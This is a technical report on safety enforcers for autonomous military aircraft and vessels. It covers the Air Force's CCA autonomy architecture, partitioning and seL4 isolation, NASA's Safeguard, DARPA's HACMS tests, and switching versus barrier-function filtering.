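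Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on February 24, and its flight included a switch from one supplier's software to another's, which the announcements earlier in the month had not mentioned. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and ran a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own mission software, Lattice, which repeated the same tests before the aircraft returned to land. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* adds that the Air Force was not then considering Lattice for Increment 1, the first batch of CCAs.

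This is good evidence that the mission software is replaceable. Two programs from different companies used the same boundary on the same aircraft, and the aircraft didn't have to land to switch between them. It is weaker evidence that any program will work on any aircraft, because Lattice and the YFQ-44A come from the same company.

Accounts also differ on which aircraft the programs have flown. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* states that Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown aircraft from both manufacturers. But in the same article, Ben Bradley of Shield AI explains that the Air Force paired his company with Anduril for flight tests, and that Hivemind flies the General Atomics CCA in simulation. Hivemind has flown another General Atomics aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger. Bradley said integrating Hivemind with a new platform takes weeks, while Open Arsenal's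 *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page on the Air Force's standards portal, promises "hours rather than months". Bradley's estimate is probably the better guide to a first integration.

Swapping a part within hours may be realistic if somebody has already adapted it. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, quotes an Air Force colonel as saying that the time needed to swap the user interface in a laboratory had fallen from four months to under five hours. That task did not involve changing the mission autonomy.

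### The contracts of 2026

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, as the FQ-42 and FQ-44. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The service bought the mission autonomy separately, through a six-year pool of six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases, and the Air Force planned to choose a primary provider by summer 2027. Lattice, which had been outside the competition in February, was one of the three funded products.

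All six must keep complying with A-GRA, and the Air Force can buy licences from any of them during the six years. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its operators' needs. Two aircraft and six suppliers make 12 possible pairings, and every software release creates a new version of some of them. Because the contracts reward suppliers for changing their software quickly in response to operators, the Air Force has good reason to want a boundary that limits how much it must recheck after each change.

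Anduril and General Atomics are on both sides of that boundary, since each makes an aircraft and belongs to the software pool. If the Air Force chose Lattice for the FQ-44, Anduril would write both the mission software and the flight software that receives its orders. The published interface would still allow the Air Force to replace Lattice later. But the same engineers might build a mistaken assumption into both programs, and an enforcer is most useful when its designers do not share the mistakes of the people whose software it checks.

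General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A in a crash in April 2026, but testing of the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A continued. In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reported that Shield AI claimed credit for this flight and for another in which several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind. The YFQ-44A also fired a missile at a digital target in July, as did the YFQ-42A in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

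The F-22 flight involved two boundaries that are easy to confuse. The pilot gives tasks to the mission autonomy, which then sends orders to the flight autonomy. A-GRA uses the second boundary to separate mission software from safety-critical software. Public accounts do not specify how detailed the orders crossing it are. Combat manoeuvring probably needs something quicker than a list of waypoints, whereas a take-off may need only a single order, because the flight autonomy can perform the whole manoeuvre. A-GRA may well carry orders at several levels of detail, in which case an enforcer at the boundary would have to cover them all.

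### The messages that cross the boundary

A-GRA draws on a message standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), which began as an initiative for unmanned aircraft. *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)* (2024), a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes UCI as a set of messages for mission-level command from one machine to another. Some of the messages carry commands, while others carry information such as what a sensor has found. The Air Force released version 2.5 on January 22, 2026.

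The core of the standard is a schema, a machine-readable file that lists each message, its fields and the type of value that each field may hold. Software can use the schema to reject a message with a word where the altitude should be, but not to judge whether an altitude is safe. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) explains that the standard does not prescribe the hardware, the operating system, or how messages are encoded and carried, and that a programme can adopt just the messages it needs.

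This freedom has created a compatibility problem. Colonel David Liu and Benjamin Noble, who lead the Air Force group responsible for these architectures, acknowledged in June 2026 that UCI lacks a common implementation. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) describes how programmes write their own extensions and then need translators to exchange messages. Version 3.0 is meant to establish a core set of messages for everyone and put the rest into separate profiles.

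Translators can change the meaning of an order. Suppose one program gives altitude above sea level and another expects height above the ground. A translator that copies the number without converting it turns "1,000 metres above sea level" into "1,000 metres above the ground". Over a plateau 800 metres high, an enforcer placed before the translator would approve an altitude of 1,000 metres above sea level, but the aircraft would fly at 1,800. The enforcer should therefore check orders after the last translation, in the form the flight autonomy will act on.

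### Airworthiness and behaviour

The Air Force announced on July 28, 2026 that it had published A-GRA together with a second template, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). A-GRA covers the messages through which mission autonomy, flight autonomy and human operators work together. The Agile Mission Suite covers the sensors, processors and software that the aircraft carries for its mission, and how they connect. It absorbed two older standards, Open Mission Systems and Big Iron, the latter for signal processing in electronic warfare (Open Arsenal, *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*).

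In its press release *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center says that two templates, A-GRA and the Agile Mission Suite, allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". Six weeks earlier, the engineers Liu and Noble had made that claim only for the Agile Mission Suite. They promised "no airworthiness impacts" from its updates, on the grounds that it isolates flight and safety functions from mission systems. For A-GRA they claimed only "reduced" impacts, and in its 2025 slides the center had likewise promised only to minimize them.

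A-GRA is a messaging standard, which does not by itself stop a faulty program from using up the processor time that the flight autonomy needs. Partitions and similar means of isolation provide that protection. New mission software might also fly the aircraft closer to its limits, or for longer at high loads, than anyone assumed when approving the airframe. How much an owner has to re-approve after an update depends on the safety case.

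Even the strong claim covers only part of safety. An aircraft is airworthy if its structure, engine, flight controls and the software that runs them are fit to fly. The hypothetical drone that flew into a ridge because its new mission software commanded it to was fully airworthy when it hit. The separation creates a place for a check that would reject such a command, but does not provide the check itself.

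Public remarks suggest that the Air Force expects the mission autonomy to avoid dangerous orders largely by itself. Jensen compared it to a student pilot, who first has to show the ability to stay in assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. He also said that in a formation of 150 aircraft, everyone must be able to trust the drones to stay in their assigned block. On this account, confidence grows with repeated good behaviour, which is a reasonable way to train a pilot. A bound, however, is supposed to hold even when the software behaves badly. Jensen's remarks do not rule out a separate check in the flight autonomy, but they do show that the replaceable software has to learn to stay in its airspace.

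Some work on limits appears to be under way. Liu and Noble list managing "geozones" and handling errors among their high-priority flight-test objectives. They also report making parts of A-GRA more precise with testable conditions and checks on field contents. Merlin Labs, which automates aircraft, is working on contingency management for A-GRA, including detecting and recovering from faults, according to FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*.

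The value of these features depends on which side of the boundary they are on. If a geozone function belongs to the mission autonomy, it helps that software plan, and the owner replaces the two together. If it belongs to the flight autonomy and can reject commands, it is an enforcer. Liu and Noble call it a "skill", which suggests but does not establish that it belongs to the mission autonomy.

This account relies on the Air Force's slides, web pages and officials because the text of A-GRA could not be read. It is therefore unclear whether the standard requires an aircraft to reject an order outside stated limits, who sets those limits, and who may override a rejection. A flight test could help answer the first question. Testers would load mission software designed to order the aircraft out of its permitted area and see whether the flight autonomy rejects the order. None of the published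 accounts of the 2026 flights describes such a test. Helfrich said both mission programs "performed as expected", so an enforcer, if there was one, may have had no orders to reject.

### PYRAMID and the Navy's architecture

The UK Ministry of Defence's PYRAMID programme divides an air system into more parts than the two-way split of a CCA. Its reference architecture has many components, each responsible for one subject, so separate components plan the route, guide the vehicle and keep it stable. Others handle operational rules and limits, authorization, and interlocks. *PYRAMID Technical Standard Guidance* (2025) also treats constraint management as a separate concept, alongside control architecture and autonomy. PYRAMID thus addresses constraints and permissions more explicitly than the public descriptions of A-GRA do.

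The *PYRAMID Exploiter's Pack* presents the PYRAMID architecture as independent of the aircraft that uses it and the computers that run it. Each programme, rather than the architecture, separates trusted from untrusted software by deciding which components need the most rigorous verification and where to run them.

That decision determines whether a constraint only influences the software or limits what it can do. For example, when the rules component reports that an area is closed, a route planner takes this as one of its inputs and plans a path around the area. If a supplier later replaces the planner with a learned one, the new planner will probably do the same, but nobody can be sure that it always will. The system enforces the constraint only if a trusted component checks the finished route and can stop the aircraft from flying it. PYRAMID has suitable components for this, but the programme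 still has to connect them in the right order.

The US Navy has its own template for uncrewed boats, ships and submersibles, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), which NAVAIR's *Avionics Architecture Team (AAT)* lists with A-GRA and UCI. UMAA groups a vessel's functions into services, including mission management, awareness of the surroundings, manoeuvring, and the engineering plant, and defines the messages between them. The manoeuvring services accept orders at more than one level, so a mission program can send a series of waypoints, a heading and speed, or, more directly, a level of propulsive effort.

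UMAA therefore leaves it partly to the vessel's builder to decide where to separate the mission software from the trusted software. A builder who wants the trusted enforcer to check whole routes can open only the waypoint service to the mission software, but the mission software then cannot make the quick heading changes it might need in a crowded harbour. If the builder also opens the heading service, the enforcer has to predict where each new heading leads. If the builder opens the lowest level as well, the enforcer has to model the vessel's motion.

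The messages allow a service to report that it rejected an order because the order failed validation, but the builder supplies most of the validation rules. For example, a vessel that needs three metres of water might receive a waypoint where the chart shows two. The manoeuvring service will reject the waypoint only if somebody has given it the chart, the vessel's draught and a rule that compares them.

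## Isolating the enforcer from the autonomy software

An enforcer that checks the mission autonomy's commands is useless if the autonomy software can bypass it, modify it or use up the processor time it needs. These failures can happen without malice, since a programming error can overwrite the memory that holds an altitude limit, and a learned planner can run for much longer in an unusually busy scene than it did in any test. The designer therefore has to isolate the enforcer so that it keeps working whatever the autonomy software does.

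### Anderson's three conditions

Computer security had this problem first. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor" for such machines. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

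- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. It kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without this restriction, even when working on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself was considered the monitor, Anderson argued, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check completely.

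On a vehicle, the rule against exceptions means that every actuator command must pass through the enforcer. An enforcer that checks headings can meet this condition if only trusted flight autonomy software can move the control surfaces and that software acts only on headings the enforcer has approved. A single unchecked route to the actuators, such as a maintenance port, breaks the condition, as it would for a weapon interlock.

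The rule against tampering requires that the autonomy software be unable to change the enforcer or its data. For example, mission software that can edit the enforcer's geofence file can change the boundary that the enforcer applies.

The size limit covers everything the enforcer relies on. A monitor with 2,000 lines of code is easy to verify, but if it runs on an operating system with several million, a fault in any of those lines might stop it.

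A vehicle's enforcer must also decide in time, which the three conditions do not require. A one-second delay in answering a request for a file only annoys the user, but the same delay in an aircraft's enforcer could let the aircraft hit a ridge, even if the enforcer's decision is correct.

### Separate computers and partitions

The simplest way to isolate an enforcer is to give it its own computer. The mission software cannot overwrite memory it isn't connected to, or use time on a processor it doesn't share. A separate computer adds weight, wiring, power consumption and cooling needs, which matter most on a small drone, and it is one more unit to buy and maintain. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, recommended studying this option alongside "virtual" machines that share one physical computer.

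As the number of computers on an aircraft grew, aircraft makers faced the same costs, and many moved several functions onto one shared machine. ARINC 653 is the main civil standard for the operating systems of such machines. Under this standard, each program runs in a partition with a fixed area of memory and fixed slots of processor time. Partitions exchange messages only through ports that the integrator sets up in advance.

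Isolation saves development work as well as hardware. Civil aviation grades the rigour of software development from level A, the most demanding, to level E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complex function it watches meets only level C. This works only if the complex function cannot interfere with the monitor. Otherwise, engineers would have to develop both to level A, which nobody yet knows how to do for a large neural network.

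### A schedule that protects the monitor

Suppose one processor runs both the mission autonomy and the enforcer, and repeats this schedule 50 times a second:

| Time in each cycle | Program running |
|---|---|
| 0–4 milliseconds | Flight autonomy |
| 4–14 milliseconds | Mission autonomy |
| 14–17 milliseconds | Enforcer |
| 17–20 milliseconds | Input and output |

The mission autonomy normally needs 8 milliseconds to produce an order. It finishes at 12 milliseconds, and the enforcer checks the order at 14. Then the aircraft flies into a crowded scene, and the same calculation takes 35 milliseconds:

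1. At 14 milliseconds a hardware timer goes off. The operating system stops the mission autonomy in the middle of its calculation and saves its progress.
2. The enforcer runs on time. It has no new order to check, so it checks whether the last accepted order is still safe, and replaces it if not.
3. The mission autonomy gets another 10 milliseconds in each of the next two cycles, and finishes in the fourth, 69 milliseconds after the start.
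4. The enforcer checks the late order at 74 milliseconds, having also run at 34 and 54.

The overload has delayed the order but not the monitor. Even if the mission autonomy got stuck in an endless loop, the enforcer would still run every 20 milliseconds. On a computer that let each program finish before starting the next, that loop would keep the enforcer from ever running again.

Fixed slots waste time when a program has nothing to do, and they limit how fast the enforcer can react. If something changes just after the enforcer reads its sensors at 14 milliseconds, the enforcer will not detect the change until 34 milliseconds and may not respond until 37. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 4.6 metres in those 23 milliseconds.

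The schedule also makes the mission software harder to replace. If a new supplier's program needs 12 milliseconds in each cycle, the integrator has to rewrite the schedule and show again that every other program on the computer meets its deadlines. An owner who expects to change the software often would benefit from leaving spare time in the mission slot from the start.

Multicore processors complicate isolation because their cores usually share memory and the connections to it. A program on one core can slow the enforcer on another by making many memory requests, even without accessing the enforcer's data. The designer has to allow for the worst-case slowdown or keep the other cores idle while the enforcer runs.

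### Separation kernels and seL4

A partition is only as reliable as the software that maintains it. In 1981 John Rushby proposed the separation kernel, a small core program that makes the partitions on one machine behave like separate machines joined only by specified wires. A hypervisor does something similar for whole operating systems, running each in a virtual machine as if it had the hardware to itself. Hypervisors suit learned software, which often depends on Linux and large libraries that nobody will verify.

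The seL4 microkernel, which has about 10,000 lines of C code, can keep components apart in this way and can also serve as a hypervisor. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes machine-checked proofs that the code meets its specification. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, no component can gain more authority than the designer's policy gives it, or read or change another component's data without permission. The protection against changes is the most valuable for an enforcer, because it prevents the planner in the next partition from altering the altitude limit, whatever code the planner contains.

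These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they do not cover timing channels, which leak information from one program to another through how long operations take. The proof about changing data does not guarantee any program a share of processor time, so the designer still needs a suitable schedule.

A hypervisor does not isolate components within the same virtual machine from one another. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that moving an entire existing system into one virtual machine adds no security or reliability. The benefit comes from dividing the system among several virtual machines, but each further division requires more re-engineering and increases the time spent passing messages.

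### What FACE conformance covers

The Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE) is a standard for avionics software that can move from one aircraft to another. A consortium of US government bodies and companies develops it through The Open Group, a standards organisation. It divides the software on a computer into five segments:

- The operating system segment manages the processor and memory.
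- The input/output services segment deals with the details of hardware connections.
- The platform-specific services segment turns data from a particular aircraft's devices into a common form.
- The transport services segment carries messages between components.
- The portable components segment holds the applications, such as a route planner.

An enforcer can also be a portable component. Its supplier could then reuse most of the code on another aircraft, and a documented data model would specify whether an altitude is measured from sea level or from the ground.

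FACE also defines profiles, which limit the operating-system functions that a component may call. The general-purpose profile allows the most functions, the security profile allows the fewest, and the safety profile, which has base and extended versions, falls in between. Allowing fewer functions leaves less operating-system code to verify under the enforcer. The safety and security profiles also require memory and time to be partitioned. A designer might therefore put a learned planner in a general-purpose partition and the enforcer in a safety partition.

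A verification authority certifies that a component conforms by checking its interfaces and data model against the standard. It does not check whether the component's decisions are sound, and airworthiness approval is a separate process. A planner that commands a flight path into a ridge can therefore conform, and so can an enforcer that approves the path because it has the wrong map. The word "safety" in a profile's name means that the permitted functions suit software that needs safety certification, but a component that uses only those functions can still make wrong decisions.

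### NASA's independent safety functions

Small drones often fly on commercial autopilots that nobody has verified to aviation standards. Many of these autopilots include a geofence, but Stevens and Atkins (2016) pointed out that the geofence relies on the same hardware and software as the rest of the autopilot. A single fault could therefore send the drone off course and disable the geofence.

NASA's Langley Research Center built a separate unit, Safeguard, to avoid this. The operator loads the boundaries, altitude limits and speed limits before flight. According to DroneBelow's summary of NASA's work, Safeguard has its own GPS receiver, so it does not have to rely on the autopilot's position. Dill et al. (2016) describe a design that needs only "a small set of verifiable functions", which restates Anderson's size condition. Young, Dill and colleagues report that the team verified the software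 to NASA's Class B and flew the unit on several vehicles.

During flight, Safeguard keeps predicting where the drone would come down if it lost all power, and warns if the predicted path crosses a boundary. According to NASA, Safeguard can prompt a drone to find another route or make an emergency landing, and if all else fails it can cut the power. If it cuts the power while the predicted impact point is still inside the boundary, the drone should fall inside too.

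NASA then made Safeguard part of a larger system on an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot. Ancel, Young and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, describe how it works:

1. Monitors on a separate onboard computer follow the battery, motors, satellite navigation, radio links and distance to obstacles.
2. A risk function estimates how likely the drone is to lose control and whether it would hurt anyone on the ground.
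3. A selection function collects the recommendations, including Safeguard's, and picks the most urgent. Landing at once has priority over flying to an assigned landing place, which has priority over hovering.
4. Another function confirms that the autopilot can safely enter the chosen mode, and the system sends the command.

Ancel, Moore and colleagues report 115 test flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. On the first 61, between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. On the other 54, which ended in October 2023, it could command the autopilot. The drone flew over an empty test range among virtual buildings and crowds. On one flight, it hovered twice near virtual buildings, and then, as it approached a crowd, began flying to its assigned landing place. Later it faced a building and a denser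 crowd at once, and correctly chose to land rather than hover. After each response, the pilot took over and flew the drone past the hazard.

The system produced outputs at least once a second without significant delays, and the autopilot executed its commands almost immediately in nearly all cases. This is good evidence that an independent computer can detect several hazards and choose the intended response. It is weaker evidence of safety in a real city, and the NASA team acknowledges that the virtual hazards did not allow full validation.

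The arrangement also falls short of Anderson's rule against exceptions. Motor commands went directly from the autopilot to the motors, and the safety system could only request a mode change from the autopilot. Ancel and colleagues recognise that a complete version would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft. Safeguard's power cut-off would bypass the autopilot, but in these tests the team replaced it with a command to land. That command went through selection software that NASA was developing only to Class C, for software that is not safety-critical, and then to the unassured autopilot, so the response lacked the higher assurance of Safeguard's warning.

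### HACMS and the Little Bird

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) treated isolation as a defence against hackers. In 2013, early in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, professional testers gained enough control over Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter to crash or divert it. The helicopter's flight computer flies it, and its mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The original mission software was one large program on Linux, with no strong internal barriers.

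According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers began with a small quadcopter of similar design and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They put seL4 on the mission computer and confined the camera software to a Linux virtual machine. Messages could reach the flight computer only through a trusted component that checked whether they came from an authorized sender.

Boeing's engineers then did most of the work of adapting the helicopter. They first ran the existing mission software in a single virtual machine, then divided it among several, and finally rewrote the critical parts as small components that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine. Because of its particular hardware, the flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without proofs comparable to seL4's. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer,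 Gacek and colleagues, 2018) considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

The testers had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The researchers then gave them control of the camera's partition, but the testers could not break out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight over Arizona with people on board. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course safely.

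A failed break-in proves little by itself because, as Anderson warned, a system's security is still unknown when testers find no way in. HACMS is more convincing because it also had proofs, though they covered less than DARPA suggests when it describes the testers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the kernel proofs and the security analysis of the whole vehicle remained informal.

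The air-vehicle project cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. That covered new tools as well as two vehicles, so it is a poor guide to what another vehicle would cost. DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

HACMS did not judge whether commands were wise. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft. This is reasonable when the danger is an impostor, but the authorized sender may be a learned planner. If the planner orders the aircraft to fly into a hill, the order is authentic and correctly formed, and the isolation will deliver it intact. The Little Bird had strong isolation but did not check behaviour, whereas NASA's drone had a check on behaviour without full control of the motors. *UAV Resilience Against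 Stealthy Attacks* (2025) likewise describes a threat to drones that rely on only one of the two protections.

### What isolation leaves open

Two programs that cannot access each other's memory may still fail together. Fenn and colleagues note that the units on an aircraft may depend on external sensors, electrical power and cooling air. If the planner's processor draws so much current that the supply voltage drops, the enforcer may restart at the moment it is needed. A separate power supply prevents this but adds weight.

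Shared sensors are harder to deal with. If both programs use a GPS receiver that is wrong by 200 metres, the planner may direct the aircraft into closed airspace and the enforcer will allow it. A second receiver helps if the first one breaks, but jamming can affect both, because they depend on the same faint satellite signals.

Running the planner and the enforcer on separate computers does not prevent design errors that they share. For example, both may use a terrain map that is missing a radio mast. A mathematical proof would not reveal the omission, because it checks the code against a specification, not against the actual terrain. Ordinary testing is still needed to find errors in the enforcer's own logic. NASA engineers bench-tested 92 configurations of their risk model, and the first pass exposed a design error, which they corrected. Isolation would have protected the faulty model from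 interference without correcting it. An estimate of how much shared failures change the expected failure rate belongs in the safety case.

The mission software can also cause harm without moving the vehicle. An enforcer that governs only the flight controls will not stop the software from radioing a false position, which might lead another aircraft to turn into the vehicle's path. The software might also send an artillery unit the wrong target location, or leave a radar on and reveal where the drone is. On the HACMS quadcopter, software in the untrusted virtual machine could not steer the vehicle but could still transmit, because the Wi-Fi link was inside that virtual machine. To control such effects, a designer has to list every output the mission software can reach, then disconnect each one or put a check on it. Some checks are easy, such as comparing a reported position with the enforcer's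 own, but the enforcer has nothing to compare with a message that describes a truck as a missile launcher.

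## Choosing between switching and filtering

An isolated enforcer still needs a rule for handling dangerous commands. It can use switching, which hands control to a backup controller, or filtering, which changes the command just enough to keep the vehicle safe. Either method can keep the vehicle inside its safe set, but they rely on different conditions and make the vehicle move differently.

### How a switch decides

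Most switching designs descend from Simplex. In Hobbs and colleagues' version for an enforcer that runs at fixed intervals, the monitor uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to predict the state that the proposed command would lead to one step later. If that state is in the safe set, the enforcer passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

The vehicle then never leaves the safe set, whatever the primary controller proposes. This guarantee holds only if the vehicle starts in the safe set, the model predicts the next state correctly, and the backup controller can keep the vehicle in the safe set from every state in it. Prediction is necessary because checking only the current state could allow a command that takes the vehicle out of the safe set before the next check.

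A backup controller that can only brake has a smaller safe set than one that can also turn, so the enforcer has to switch to it earlier.

### How a filter decides

A filter solves a small optimization problem each time the primary controller issues a command. Hobbs and colleagues call the method active set invariance filtering. It usually relies on a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The problem is to choose the command u that

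minimizes ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + αh(x) ≥ 0, with u in U.

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the state of the vehicle.
- u_des is the command that the primary controller wants, and u is the command that the filter sends.
- ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared size of the change.
- U is the set of commands that the vehicle can physically carry out.
- f(x) is the rate at which the state would change if the command were zero, and g(x) gives the effect of each command on that rate.
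- ∇h(x), the gradient, gives how much h changes with each state variable.
- α is a positive number that the designer chooses, in units of "per second".

The product of the gradient and the square bracket is the rate at which h changes over time, so the constraint amounts to dh/dt ≥ −αh. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.)

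If the vehicle starts with h at zero or above, the constraint keeps it there, provided that:

- the real vehicle behaves like the model
- h is smooth, with a gradient that is not zero on the edge of the safe set, and f and g contain no sudden jumps
- every state in the safe set has at least one command in U that satisfies the constraint.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge of the method is finding a large set that meets it. Where the condition fails, the problem has no solution, so the filter has no safe command to send. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) cites this as a way for filters to become unsafe.

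### One boundary, two responses

Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a boundary at v = 20 m/s and can brake at up to a = 4 m/s². It needs five seconds and v²/(2a) = 50 metres to stop. An ideal switch, with no delay and perfect sensors, therefore does nothing until the vehicle is 50 metres from the boundary. It then applies full braking, and the vehicle stops at the boundary.

For the filter, let d be the distance to the boundary. The obvious choice, h = d, does not work. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter cannot influence it with the command it is about to send. A better choice is

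h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Let u be the acceleration towards the boundary, so that a negative u means braking. Then

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

and requiring this to be at least −αh gives, for a moving vehicle,

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

With only one command and one limit, the optimization is simple. The filter sends the primary controller's command or the limit, whichever is lower. With α = 0.5 per second, the limits for a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second are:

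| Distance to boundary | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 60 m | 2 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 (steady cruise) |
| 80 m | 30 m | −1 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

A vehicle that has run with the filter since the 90-metre mark will have slowed before it reaches the distance in the bottom row. If its primary controller is still set to hold 20 metres per second, the vehicle will be moving at about 17 metres per second when it is 52 metres away, and its braking will peak at about 3.3 m/s². Seven seconds after the 90-metre mark, it is about 2 metres from the boundary and moving at about 2 metres per second. The switched vehicle also takes seven seconds from that mark to stop, two at full speed and five under full braking. The filter therefore avoids the jolt and takes almost no extra time.

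The filter can slow a vehicle that was never in danger, such as one whose primary controller planned to cruise to 60 metres and then turn away. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its constraint, but the constraint is stricter than safety requires. The designer can relax it by raising α. At α = 2 per second, the filter does not alter steady cruise until 60 metres and then brakes more sharply. At very high values, it behaves almost like the switch.

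In this example, the vehicle can always comply while h is zero or more, because the limit then never falls below −4. But if the vehicle were 45 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, the formula would require 4.5 m/s² of braking, which is more than the vehicle can produce. Delay or sensor error could put the vehicle in that state, so both designs need a margin.

### Computing the safe set in advance or in flight

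The formula for h is an explicit design, in which designers work out the safe set beforehand and the enforcer only evaluates an expression. In an implicit design, the onboard computer simulates the backup manoeuvre. It checks that every simulated point satisfies the constraints and that the path ends in a backup set, a small collection of states where the vehicle can remain indefinitely, such as standing still or circling.

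The two designs give the same result for the braking vehicle, since the simulated stop ends short of the boundary exactly when h is positive. Hobbs and colleagues tested explicit and implicit versions of both a switch and a filter on a similar problem, with a primary controller that commanded full acceleration towards the boundary. The two switches behaved almost identically, and so did the two filters, which acted more gradually and slightly earlier than the switches. How the enforcer determines the safe set therefore made little difference to the motion, although it greatly affects the engineering.

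General methods for computing a safe set in advance often divide each state variable into steps and check every combination. With 100 steps per variable, the braking vehicle's two variables give 10,000 combinations. An aircraft model with eight variables gives 10¹⁶, and one with 16 gives 10³², far more than any computer could store. Other methods look for a formula that describes part of the safe set, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this part may be much smaller than the whole, in which case the enforcer intervenes unnecessarily.

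A simulation follows one path from one state, so adding variables slows it down but does not multiply the number of cases. If a new obstacle appears, the computer can change an input without having to recompute the whole set.

Errors in the model accumulate along a simulated path, so a long backup manoeuvre is harder to predict than a short one. The computer also checks only a finite number of points along the path. If an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and the computer checks a point every half second, the points are 100 metres apart, and the check could miss a radio mast between them. Smaller steps or stricter limits at each point can deal with this. A designer can also compute a larger backup set in advance, which shortens the path the computer has to simulate in flight.

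Simulation takes more computation for a filter than for a switch. A switch needs only a yes or no from each simulation, while a standard filter also needs the gradient, which means calculating how the simulated path would change if each state variable were slightly different. For n variables, this adds n² quantities to the simulation, which is 64 for an aircraft with eight variables and 57,600 for a group of aircraft with 240 variables in total.

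### When the backup is unverified too

Conventional Simplex requires a backup controller that somebody has proved safe. This is reasonable for a car that only has to brake, but much harder for 15 aircraft converging on one point. Mehmood and colleagues removed the requirement by having the enforcer check each backup plan when it is made. In their Black-Box Simplex Architecture, the enforcer always holds one plan that it has already checked, and each step goes as follows:

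1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and then brings the vehicle to safety.
3. The enforcer simulates the plan. If the plan is safe for all future time, it replaces the stored one.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

In the earlier braking example, suppose the enforcer checks the plan every tenth of a second. When the vehicle is 53 metres from the boundary, the new plan is to cruise for one step, which covers 2 metres, and then brake. The vehicle would stop 1 metre short of the boundary, so the enforcer accepts the plan. At 51 metres, the same plan would take the vehicle 1 metre past the boundary, so the enforcer rejects it and follows the stored plan, whose next instruction is to brake.

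Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided it begins with a safe plan and the enforcer accepts only plans that stay safe under every disturbance the model allows. They also prove that the primary controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the enforcer always recognises it as safe. The first theorem's conditions are much easier to meet, since an enforcer could satisfy the one that applies to it by rejecting every new plan.

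In one simulation of the design, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The enforcer rejected the new plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

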